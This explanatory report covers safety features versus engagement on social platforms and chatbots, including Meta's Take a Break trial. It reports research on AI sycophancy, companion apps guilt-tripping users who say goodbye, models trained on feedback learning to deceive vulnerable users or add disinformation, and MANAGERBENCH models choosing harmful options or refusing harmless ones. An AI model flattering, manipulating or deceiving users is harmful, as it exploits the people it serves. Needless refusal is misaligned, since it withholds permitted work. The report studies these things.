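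Nextdoor lost little, while the Indian app lost a lot, because Nextdoor kept its personalised feed and removed only offensive posts, which were rare. Without the filter, about 1 post view in 1,700 was of an offensive post. On the Indian app, where Kalra used a much lower threshold for counting a post as offensive, the rate was about 1 in 13. People who write to their neighbours under their own names probably have more reason to be polite, although neither trial tested this. A platform whose users post anonymously to strangers may have much more to remove and may lose more by removing it.

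### Hiding a larger share of posts

An experiment on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube falls between these two. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, to install a browser extension on their computers. The extension recorded their activity for two weeks, then hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group for six weeks without telling them. The threshold was a toxicity score of 0.3, meant to capture text that three in ten people would call toxic. The extension hid about 7 per cent of the posts, comments and replies that would have appeared.

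Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9.2 per cent. Ad views fell by 27 per cent on Facebook and by 6 per cent on Twitter. At the ad prices of the time, the estimated revenue loss over the six weeks was about $440 in total, or around 60 cents per participant. People whose feeds the extension had cleaned also wrote less toxic posts, by 30 per cent on Facebook and 25 per cent on Twitter. The Nextdoor filters produced no such change.

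| Experiment | What changed in the feed | Use | Ad views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian video app, 2023 | Random posts replaced the personalised feed | Time down 35% | Not reported (all posts viewed down 14%) |
| Browser extension | About 7% of text items hidden | Time on Facebook down 9.2% | Down 27% on Facebook, 6% on Twitter |
| Nextdoor, 2023–24 | About 1 post view in 1,700 hidden, plus some comments | Visits down 0.7% (not significant) | Down 5% (not significant) |

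Time or visits fell more in the experiments that changed a larger share of the feed, so the results may not contradict each other. Three experiments on different platforms can't prove this, and the exact percentages for the extension are uncertain because the sample was only 742 people.

Some of the lost time went to competitors. People with the extension spent 1.8 minutes a day more on websites where it hid nothing, a rise of 22 per cent, and most of the increase was on other social media such as Reddit. These figures come from the January 2025 version of the paper by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, and the abstract of the May 2026 revision lists the move to other platforms as one of its three main results from the field. A rule that bound every platform would leave users with fewer places to go, so each company should lose less, but none of the experiments here tested such a rule.

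A platform could also recover some of the money if advertisers paid more to appear beside cleaner posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found no good causal evidence on this and suspect the effect is small. Many advertisers said they were worried about their brands after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022. The average price of a thousand ad views there fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, but rose to $2.23 by 2024.

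The lost engagement does not mean that people prefer toxic feeds. In a survey experiment with 4,120 people, the same researchers found that those who saw more toxic posts were 18 per cent more likely to click through to the comments. But they also found some evidence that people wanted more money to read additional hateful posts than to read neutral ones. Someone can dislike a post and still be drawn to the argument in the comments. People asked for about the same money to read merely profane posts as milder ones, and found the profane posts more entertaining.

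Hiding toxic posts may also fail to protect the person who would have read them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, ran a similar six-week experiment with 664 users of Facebook, X (formerly Twitter) and Reddit. They expected that filtering could either help or hurt. Among people with the filter, symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding the same amount of harmless content at random had no such effect. People with the filter also reported more loneliness, perhaps because they could no longer see what their friends were arguing about. This is one fairly small study with a surprising result, and it leaves out any benefit to the targets of abuse. Still, it gives companies a real argument against toxicity filters based on users'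 welfare rather than revenue.

### Changing the order of posts

Platforms can promote better posts as well as hide bad ones. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of doing so on 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. They, too, used a browser extension to change people's feeds, this time on Facebook, Reddit and X. One version moved up posts that showed compassion or reasoning and moved down insults and moral outrage. Another added news from reliable sources with a range of political views.

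With all five combined, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, changes of around 20 seconds. The rise on X suggests that the platform's own algorithm was not maximizing the time people spent there. If so, the company could have had both a less hostile feed and more engagement. But the effect depended on the method. One of the five, which replaced political posts with ones that both Republicans and Democrats were likely to value, reduced time on X and had no clear effect on Facebook or Reddit.

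Dislike between supporters of the two parties fell slightly, by 0.027 standard deviations on the researchers' index. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly those who got extra news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. The version that moved insults down reduced hostility without significantly worsening people's experiences, so it looks like the best of the five, though it still tended to reduce time on Facebook and Reddit.

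Bluesky, a smaller network, lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers could compare algorithms there without a browser extension. They assigned 2,000 Americans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the same election, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another showed the newest first, and the third limited the reach of the most extreme and prolific posters. People with the third feed saw less toxic content than people with the engagement feed and, after the election, said they enjoyed Bluesky more. The engagement feed didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. However, greater enjoyment doesn't necessarily mean more revenue, and Bluesky's users lean left, so a larger commercial platform might get a different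 result.

### What a short test can miss

Companies rarely run tests for as long as six months. Most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less, according to a survey of 13 organisations cited in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). The paper came out of a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities discussed how well short tests predict long-run results.

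A short test usually predicts the direction of a long-term effect well. The experts agreed that an effect seldom changes from a gain to a loss or the reverse. In 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 per cent of the time. So a company that sees a safety feature reducing engagement in its second week has some reason to expect the loss to continue. But the experts named changes to content quality as one of the main exceptions, and many safety features change content quality.

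The clearest case comes from Facebook, which switched off several quality filters for a random group of users, most importantly those against clickbait and pages that exist to show ads. Cunningham and colleagues report that these users were more active after one month, seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts, but less active than everyone else after two years. A team that looked only at the first month would have concluded that the filters reduced engagement, when in the long run they increased it. Similarly, when YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, it lost 0.5 per cent of watch time after three weeks, but by three months watch time had recovered and was higher than in the comparison group.

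These cases are probably not typical. Sigerson and colleagues think published work exaggerates how common reversals are, because a reversal makes a better story. Losses can also grow. When Facebook gave people a partly chronological feed in 2018, time spent was down 3 per cent after ten days and still falling when the experiment ended.

Google found that an extra search ad brings in money at once, but if the ad is bad, people learn to ignore ads, which costs Google revenue later. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, call this "ads blindness" and describe how they measured it. In the accompanying paper, *Focus on the Long-Term*, they report that the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked on drove the effect, and that Google used the findings to halve the number of ads on mobile search.

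Later work on the music service Pandora found an even longer delay. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) divided almost 35 million listeners into nine groups that heard different amounts of advertising for 21 months. In the long run, listeners were about three times as sensitive to ads as a short experiment would have suggested. Reducing ads is not itself a safety feature, but a company that judges any kind of restraint by its first few weeks of revenue may see the loss before the gain has had much time to appear.

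The number of daily users is especially slow to respond. At the workshop, participants from social media companies said that a change in ranking takes about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on this number. If the effect builds up smoothly, the share of it that is visible after t days is

1 − 2^(−t/30)

which is about 28 per cent after two weeks. A feature that will eventually bring in 1 per cent more daily users would then show a gain of less than 0.3 per cent at the launch review, and could easily look like nothing. The same problem may arise with chatbots, where the change is to the model or its instructions.

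Two testing habits put safety features at a further disadvantage. Teams tend to stop ordinary tests early when the effect is very large, whether good or bad, so a feature that loses a lot of engagement at first is unlikely to get the months it might need to recover. Short tests also include too many heavy users and leave out anyone who doesn't open the app during the test. If harassment has driven people away, these tests won't measure the benefit of a filter that would eventually bring them back.

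### How many people a test needs

A long test also has to be large enough to see what it is looking for. Analysts commonly want 80 per cent power, which means an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of a chosen size if it is real. They also use a 5 per cent significance level, which means that when a feature does nothing, they will wrongly see an effect 5 per cent of the time. For an average, such as visits per person, the number of people needed in each group is

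n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ²

Here δ is the change the analysts want to detect, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much people differ from one another. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

In Nextdoor's 2022 trial, people in the comparison group averaged 23.0 sessions in the month before it began, with a standard deviation of 36.6. A 2 per cent change is 0.46 sessions, so

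n = 2 × 7.84 × 36.6²/0.46² ≈ 99,000

A test with about 100,000 people in each group can therefore detect a 2 per cent loss of visits.

Detecting the halving of a harm that strikes 1 person in 100,000 takes far more people. For a rate, the formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the rate without the feature (0.00001) and p₂ the rate with it (0.000005). This gives about 4.7 million people in each group, 47 times as many as the test of visits needed.

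The largest platforms have enough users for the bigger test. Kalra's experiment covered 8 million people, close to the 9.4 million required. A start-up with a million users can't run even the smaller test. But even a large platform needs to find out who was harmed. If one victim in ten reports the harm, the recorded rate drops to 1 in a million, and the test needs 47 million people in each group.

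Analysts can detect smaller changes in visits by comparing each person with their own past behaviour, which removes much of the variation between light and heavy users. Grüning and Katsaros did this, and their figures imply that 50,000 people in each group were enough to detect a change of about 1.5 per cent in visits. The method helps little with rare harms, because almost nobody has suffered one before the experiment.

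A company that insists on a statistically significant gain will therefore reject nearly every feature meant to prevent rare harms, including the good ones. It could instead judge a feature by its effect on a more common event that leads to the harm. Nextdoor's trials easily detected a fall in views of offensive posts, and a platform could also count messages from strangers to children, or clicks on scam ads. The company would then need other evidence that fewer of these events lead to less harm, because the mental health experiment suggests it shouldn't assume so.

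A company could decide before a test how much loss it would accept, and launch if the confidence interval rules out anything worse. With a limit of 3 per cent, Nextdoor's 2023 filter would pass on visits, where the worst plausible loss was 2.6 per cent, but fail on advertisements, where it was 11 per cent. It would fail on advertisements because the interval was wide. A test with four times as many people would halve that width, so there would be reason to run a larger test before dropping the filter.

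If the filter works, waiting for a larger test leaves users without its protection. A company can avoid most of this harm by launching the filter for almost everyone and withholding it from a small random group for a year or two, as Facebook did with its quality filters. The company can then measure the filter's effect on retention while most users have it, though the small group goes without the protection until the test ends.

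## Chatbot experiments: what users reward and what it does to them

A company that runs a chatbot can ask people whether they liked an answer, instead of guessing from how long they stayed. Their approval can still be a poor guide to their interests. Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel often can't tell good advice from pleasant advice, and in experiments people have rated the pleasant kind higher. Companies can also train the next version of the model on those ratings, so a preference that people show in a few conversations can affect every conversation with that version.

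### Agreeing with claims and siding with people

Sycophancy became a public issue in spring 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had flattered users too much. Researchers had mostly measured it as agreement with claims that anyone can check, such as a user's statement that Nice is the capital of France. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) widened the definition to include what they call social sycophancy, which is excessive affirmation of a user's actions, perspective or self-image. The two kinds can conflict. If a user writes that they think they did something wrong, and the chatbot answers that they did what was right for them, it flatters the user by contradicting them.

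The researchers used human judgements as the standard, because nobody can look up whether a person behaved well in a family dispute. They tested 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, on 3,027 requests for advice and 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute, choosing only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of these. They endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful or dishonest acts on which they took a clear position.

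Overall, Cheng and colleagues report that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. This is probably a gap in percentage points, because the human rate for the forum posts was zero, so a relative increase can't be calculated for them. The figure for advice requests also leaves out replies that took no clear side, and the median model took a side on only 885 of the 3,027 requests.

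The forum posts are weaker evidence than they seem because the crowd had blamed every author, so a model that disagreed with the crowd at random would also have scored as sycophantic. Including posts where the crowd had backed the author would have shown whether the models erred mainly in authors' favour. The advice requests are a fairer test, because humans endorsed 39 per cent of the actions in them and the models endorsed far more.

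### What a conversation does to people

The same researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 people to see what sycophantic advice does. (The October 2025 version of the paper had two experiments and 1,604 people.) In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in eight rounds of live chat. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) explains that the researchers steered these participants towards ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts, partly to avoid distressing anyone.

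After the live chats, people who had talked to the sycophantic model felt more in the right than the others, by about one point on a seven-point scale, or 25 per cent. They were also 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where feeling in the right rose by 62 and 43 per cent and willingness to make amends fell by 28 and 21 per cent. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50 per cent of those who had read sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the rest. The reply's tone, whether warm or mechanical, made no significant difference to people's judgements, and neither did believing that a human had written it.

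People still preferred the model that had this effect on them. They rated its replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more, and said they were about 13 per cent more likely to return to it with similar questions. A company that looked only at these ratings would launch the sycophantic version.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval, which makes the effects hard to interpret. Some of the difference may come from the critical model making people doubt themselves, and its lower ratings may partly reflect people's dislike of being criticized. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, nobody had independently established who was right, so participants who came away feeling justified may have been right.

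Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot. Cheng and Lee worked on this paper too. The researchers made the neutral version by having the model remove any validating language from its replies in a second pass. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's point of view less, than one with the neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a good part of the earlier effect may have come from the critical replies.

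Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who had a chatbot talked to it 12 times about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, chosen because uncritical support could do some harm. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with other people, and their mood was no worse.

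They also became relatively more inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot. People in the neutral group still clearly preferred to ask friends and family, but in the sycophantic group that preference was about a third of a point weaker. A company would see this as a sign of a better product, although some of this shift may harm people's relationships. All these effects are small, and three weeks is too short to know whether they would grow.

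### What people choose, and whether they would pay for it

In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people had a short conversation with each of three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and picked the one they would most like to continue with. Most (54.6 per cent) picked the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging chatbot more often said that its advice was the most objective.

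Many people wanted to feel understood and got what they wanted, so they were not simply mistaking flattery for good advice. That is a real benefit, and a reason not to treat every agreeable reply as a harm. But 45.4 per cent preferred one of the other two chatbots, so a company that gave everyone the most popular one would leave nearly half of its users without their favourite.

Some users strongly dislike flattery. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, from the second half of 2025. People complained about praise at the start of every answer and about the chatbot's approval of business plans they had deliberately made bad. They compared its answers with those of rival chatbots, or wrote instructions to make it more critical. Some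 suspected that the offers of more help at the end of its answers were meant to keep them talking. Other users, often isolated or dealing with trauma, sought affirmation.

The researchers found these posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so we can't use them to estimate what share of users minds it. The posts do show how flattery could cost a company money. Users who notice it may stop trusting the answers, and those who compare chatbots have already tried a competitor.

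None of these experiments measured revenue. A 13 per cent higher score for willingness to return doesn't mean that 13 per cent more people return, let alone that they pay. A company that charges a flat monthly fee for its chatbot earns nothing extra from a longer conversation. It needs customers to renew, and their decision may depend more on whether the chatbot helped with their work than on how it made them feel about a quarrel.

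The three-week trial is a weak test of retention because participants earned a $10 bonus for finishing, which would have kept many bored people in the study. About 16 per cent of people with a chatbot failed to complete all 12 sessions, and the share did not differ significantly between the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions. If flattery made people much keener to return, fewer users of the sycophantic version might have dropped out. A company could test this much better by giving a less sycophantic model to a random group of subscribers for six months and comparing renewals.

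### Replies that keep people from leaving

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant, have a more direct reason to prolong conversations, since many earn money from advertisements, subscriptions or in-app purchases. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when users say goodbye. Across three sets of real conversations, the share that included a goodbye ranged from 11.5 to 23.2 per cent, and users said goodbye more often after long chats. These goodbyes give the app a clear sign that a user is about to leave.

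The researchers tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o pose as a user. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers read all 1,200 replies to the goodbyes and looked for emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something the user would miss, or ignoring the goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of replies were manipulative. The rates were 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai.

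The sixth app, Flourish, had none, which shows that a companion app can let people leave politely. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated public purpose as well as a commercial one. Its result is much weaker evidence that the company's legal form made the difference, because Flourish also had a different aim and, unlike the others, sold no premium extras at the time. The profit-seeking apps also varied widely, and Chai's rate was closer to Flourish's than to PolyBuzz's.

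De Freitas and colleagues could not tell where the manipulative replies came from. A company might have instructed the model to write them, or trained it on data that rewarded long conversations. The model might also have picked up the clingy style from fiction, and on some of these apps users create the characters themselves. The audit shows that the apps sent manipulative replies, but not whether anyone at the companies intended them to.

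To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with a neutral farewell or with one of five manipulative replies based on those from the real apps. People could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies in a made-up app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to quit the app or criticise it to others, and how liable they held the company. The table combines the two experiments. An asterisk marks a rating that differs significantly from the one for the neutral farewell. All five manipulative replies significantly increased messages and time.

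| Reply to the goodbye | Messages afterwards | Seconds afterwards | Intention to quit | Bad word of mouth | Perceived liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 35 | 58 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 36 | 64 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74* | 67* | 76* |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60* | 52* | 61 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 39 | 66* |
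| "I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70* | 62* | 76* |

The most effective reply to a goodbye was the promise of one more thing to say. The paper's figure of up to 14 times more engagement comes from this reply and refers to the number of messages. The baseline was very low because most people who got a neutral farewell sent nothing more. The gain in time was about 82 seconds. Many of the extra messages were probably people asking what the one more thing was.

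Even so, 82 seconds could matter to a company. If 11.5 to 23.2 per cent of conversations end with a goodbye and the effect is the same in each, the average conversation gets 9 to 19 seconds longer, which is 1 to 2 per cent of a 15-minute chat. That is a bigger gain than Kuaishou's agents got from all their changes to its video feed.

Curiosity explained much of the extra engagement after the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five manipulative replies, as people told the chatbot off. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the hint made people more curious but barely changed how much they expected to enjoy continuing. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had carried on after a manipulative reply, and in about three-quarters of them the user said again that they wanted to leave. An A/B test would record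 all of this as a rise in engagement.

The crude tactics, pleading and grabbing, made people much more likely to say they would quit, warn others and hold the company liable. The hint had no significant effect on any of these ratings, although people recognised it as manipulative. A company that cared only about its own interests would therefore have good reason to drop the pleading and keep the hint.

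These ratings also measure only what people said they would do after reading a single exchange. A hint that works once may become irritating by the tenth time. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps tend to lose many users in the long run despite very long sessions, and the experiment was too short to show whether the hint adds to those losses.

### How a rating becomes a training signal

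A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents (pretraining). The developer then trains it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and, after that, usually on people's judgments of which of two answers to the same question is better. Some developers also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the public.

In the standard method, the developer uses the choices to build a reward model, a separate program that gives every answer a score. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the reward model's estimate of the chance that people prefer the first is

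1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

Suppose two answers contain equally good advice, but one also flatters the user, and people choose that one 55 per cent of the time. The reward model fits these choices by scoring the flattering answer 0.2 higher, but it doesn't record why people chose it.

The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If c is the strength of the penalty, the best solution changes the odds of getting the first answer instead of the second to

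new odds = old odds × e^((r₁ − r₂)/c)

With c = 0.1, the odds of the flattering answer rise by a factor of about 7.4. A chatbot that flattered in 20 per cent of such cases would now flatter in 65 per cent, even though 45 per cent of people preferred the plain answer. Real training is more complicated, but the example shows how a slight preference among users can become a strong tendency in the model. Raising the penalty to c = 1 would hold flattery to about 23 per cent, but the model would also learn less of anything useful in the ratings.

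Some developers train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, using a method called direct preference optimisation. A company can also favour flattery without training on ratings, if it tests several finished versions on users and launches the one they like best.

However, user ratings are not the only source of sycophancy. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) examined 741 versions of models from 30 open model lineages, saved at different stages of training. They gave each version a short moral story, such as one about someone putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They then inserted a verdict as if the model had given it, and had the user disagree. They measured how much more often the model dropped the verdict after the disagreement than after a neutral remark.

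Most of the models gave way to users before preference training began. In one, OLMo-3 7B, the extra rate of giving way rose from 24 to 59 percentage points during an earlier stage, when the developers added data that included instructions and answers. All the training after pretraining, including any preference training, raised the rate in some models and lowered it in others, typically by about 11 points. But preference training strongly influenced which questions a model gave way on.

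So a sycophantic chatbot doesn't prove that its maker chased approval, and leaving user ratings out of the training wouldn't be enough to fix it. The study covered changed verdicts, but not praise or emotional support. It also didn't test what happens when a company trains a model on ratings from its own customers.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive to get good ratings. When only 2 per cent of the simulated users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else. If a real chatbot did the same, a tester who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would find, on average, one with a vulnerable user. Average satisfaction would also look fine, because the manipulated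 users would be among those giving high ratings.

### Training for sales, votes and attention

Businesses that build on language models can also train them to win customers. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested how this affects honesty. The researchers had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on both and chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the version most of them chose. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

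The researchers compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new items per task. In the abstract, they report a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods, and the "sales" are choices by simulated customers. The next table gives gains and harms for the same model and the same training method, text feedback. The gain is the trained model's share of wins minus 50 per cent, in percentage points.

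| Task and model | Gain against the original | False or misleading content before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |

The 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing in the first row amounts to about 27 misleading pitches out of 1,024 instead of 23, a difference that could easily be chance. The strongest result is for Qwen on social media, where the number of posts with disinformation rose from about 17 to 49. In one of those posts, the model changed a death toll of 78 to 80. With Llama, the same training on the same task made disinformation less common.

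The models became less honest in five of the six cases, even though they were instructed to stick to the facts. The pattern changed when El and Zou gave the simulated audience only demographic details, such as age and income, instead of biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language still increased on average, but election disinformation did not, and posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour became slightly rarer.

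Training on actual sales, minus returns, might produce more honest pitches, because real customers, unlike a simulated audience, can check a claim against what they know about the product and return a phone case that turns out not to be silicone. El and Zou also tested one of their trained models on people, who preferred its sales pitches to the original model's in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the pitches had become more appealing, though the test involved no purchases.

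El and Zou also tried to train one of OpenAI's models through the company's own service. A safety feature rejected the election task, but they found no comparable block for sales or social media, so businesses were still free to train the models for engagement.

A company can make a model pursue a business goal by writing the goal into its instructions, without further training. *MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) gave models the role of a manager with a target to meet, such as a higher crop yield. Each model had to choose between an option that met the target but harmed some people and a safe option that missed it. GPT-4o chose the safe option in 44 per cent of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56, GPT-5 in about 88 and Claude Sonnet 4 in 96. When asked directly, the models generally recognised which option was harmful.

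The more careful models were often careful when they didn't need to be. In a second set of scenarios, meeting the target damaged only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, but Claude Sonnet 4 chose to meet it just 13 per cent of the time. A business would find such a model nearly useless as a manager and might replace it with a less careful one.

These scenarios are artificial and offer only two options, and developers have since released newer models. But the wording of an instruction can make a large difference. When the researchers added "Make sure that you achieve your goal. Nothing else matters", the share of cases in which Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the safe option fell from 56 per cent to less than 1 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 4, it fell only from 96 to 90 per cent. A growth team that added such a line to its instructions could therefore do far more harm with one company's model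 than with another's.

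## Court evidence: Instagram's teen safety tools

Lawsuits can produce evidence about a company's reasons that experiments on users can't, because lawyers can demand internal documents and question staff under oath. In August 2026, a federal trial in Oakland, California, examined in unusual detail a small safety feature called Take a Break, a reminder for Instagram users who had been scrolling for a while. Four states (California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey) accused Meta of designing its apps to hook young people and misleading the public about the dangers. Meta denied both accusations.

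The trial ended in a settlement before any verdict. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California had let the case go ahead in her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). She wrote that Meta's own documents supported the states' theory that its time-limiting tools were merely a "public relations stunt". But because Meta had asked her to reject the case without a trial, she had to read the evidence in the way that most favoured the states. Her remark therefore means only that they had enough evidence for a trial.

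Even a verdict might not have settled why Meta made its choices. Gonzalez Rogers said the trial was about whether Meta had lied about its features, and that there would have been no case if Meta had said nothing, according to The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*.

### How few teenagers used the reminder

Instagram launched Take a Break in December 2021 as an opt-in tool. Users turned it on in the settings and chose a time limit, such as 10 minutes, according to Digital Trends' *Instagram's Take a Break feature will nudge teens to spend less time*. Once they had scrolled for that long, they saw a message suggesting a pause and could dismiss it with a tap.

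George Volichenko, a data scientist, joined Instagram's wellbeing team in April 2022 and left the following February. Early in the job, he had to find out how many teenagers were using the tool. He told the jury that it was two or three in every 1,000 regular teenage users, or "a drop in the ocean", as MLex (2026) reported from the courtroom. An internal document gave a higher figure of 1.8 per cent, according to SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*. The figures that came up at the trial seem to count different things:

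| Share of teenagers | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.165% | Users who turned the tool on and then took a break |
| About 0.2% | Users of the tool, in a later review |
| 1.8% | Users who had adopted the tool, in an internal document |
| 33% | Teenagers who had heard of the tool, in surveys |
| More than 90% | Those who kept the reminders on, out of those who had set them |

If the 0.165 and 1.8 per cent figures date from about the same time, only about one in eleven teenagers who had the tool turned on took a break.

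The last figure in the table is the one Instagram published. In a blog post at the launch, Mosseri (2021), in *Raising the Standard for Protecting Teens and Supporting Parents Online*, reported from early tests that "once teens set the reminders, more than 90% of them keep them on". This can be true even if hardly anyone uses the tool. The share of all teenagers who end up with the reminders is

share who set them × share of those who keep them

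and the blog post gave only the second number. Out of 100,000 teenagers, 1.8 per cent is 1,800. If 90 per cent of them keep the reminders, 1,620 teenagers have them and 98,380 don't.

The 90 per cent figure is also weak evidence of how well the tool worked. Teenagers who seek out a reminder are probably the most willing to put up with it, and someone who dismisses every message without pausing still counts as having kept the reminders on.

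Mosseri confirmed in court that parents had no way of knowing at the time that only 1 or 2 per cent of teenagers would use the tool, and that Meta had never disclosed the figure, according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta in child safety trial* (2026). Whether the blog post was misleading depends partly on what Meta knew when it published the post. Volichenko joined the team four months later, so his measurements came after the post, but SBS reported that early testing had already shown low use.

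### Why it stayed opt-in

Volichenko's team wanted Instagram to turn the reminder on by default. The team thought it was unrealistic to ask for this for all teenagers, so it proposed the default only for the youngest users, when they joined at 13. Leadership turned that down too. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," Volichenko testified, according to *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026).

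He also said managers feared a sharp fall in the core metrics because "multiple levels of leadership will have to report it up" and explain why, according to MLex. A manager who approved the default would have to answer for any lost usage within weeks, but would not be asked to explain any improvement in teenagers' sleep. Managers in that position might reject the change even if the company as a whole would have accepted the loss.

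Volichenko was describing a fear, though, and fears about metrics can be exaggerated. He also said default-on tools would have had a "notable negative impact" on engagement, but this appears to have been a forecast. Instagram could have tested it by turning the reminder on for a small random group of 13-year-olds.

Internal documents support his account of the motive. According to one from 2023, Instagram relied mainly on opt-in tools "to minimize harm to the ecosystem", and this had been ineffective at reducing problematic use, MLex (2026) reported in its coverage of the next day of the trial. "Ecosystem" presumably means overall use of the app. According to another document, Instagram had limited how many users it told about the tools, and how often, for a similar reason. The documents are better evidence than a former employee's memory, because staff wrote them while the tools were still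 opt-in and Meta had little reason to make itself look bad. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, who still worked for Meta, also testified that the company knew fewer people would use the tools if they weren't on by default.

Another document, a 2023 Instagram presentation that the judge quoted, suggests that the managers may have been protecting the wrong metric. In it, 56 per cent of the teenagers surveyed said they found it hard to manage their time on social media. Those who said it interfered with their lives were 2.1 times more likely to delete Instagram. This is only a correlation, and a reminder wouldn't change much if few people obeyed it. But if a better tool had reduced the interference, Instagram might have lost some minutes per user and kept more users. Facebook's quality filters similarly reduced activity at first and increased it later.

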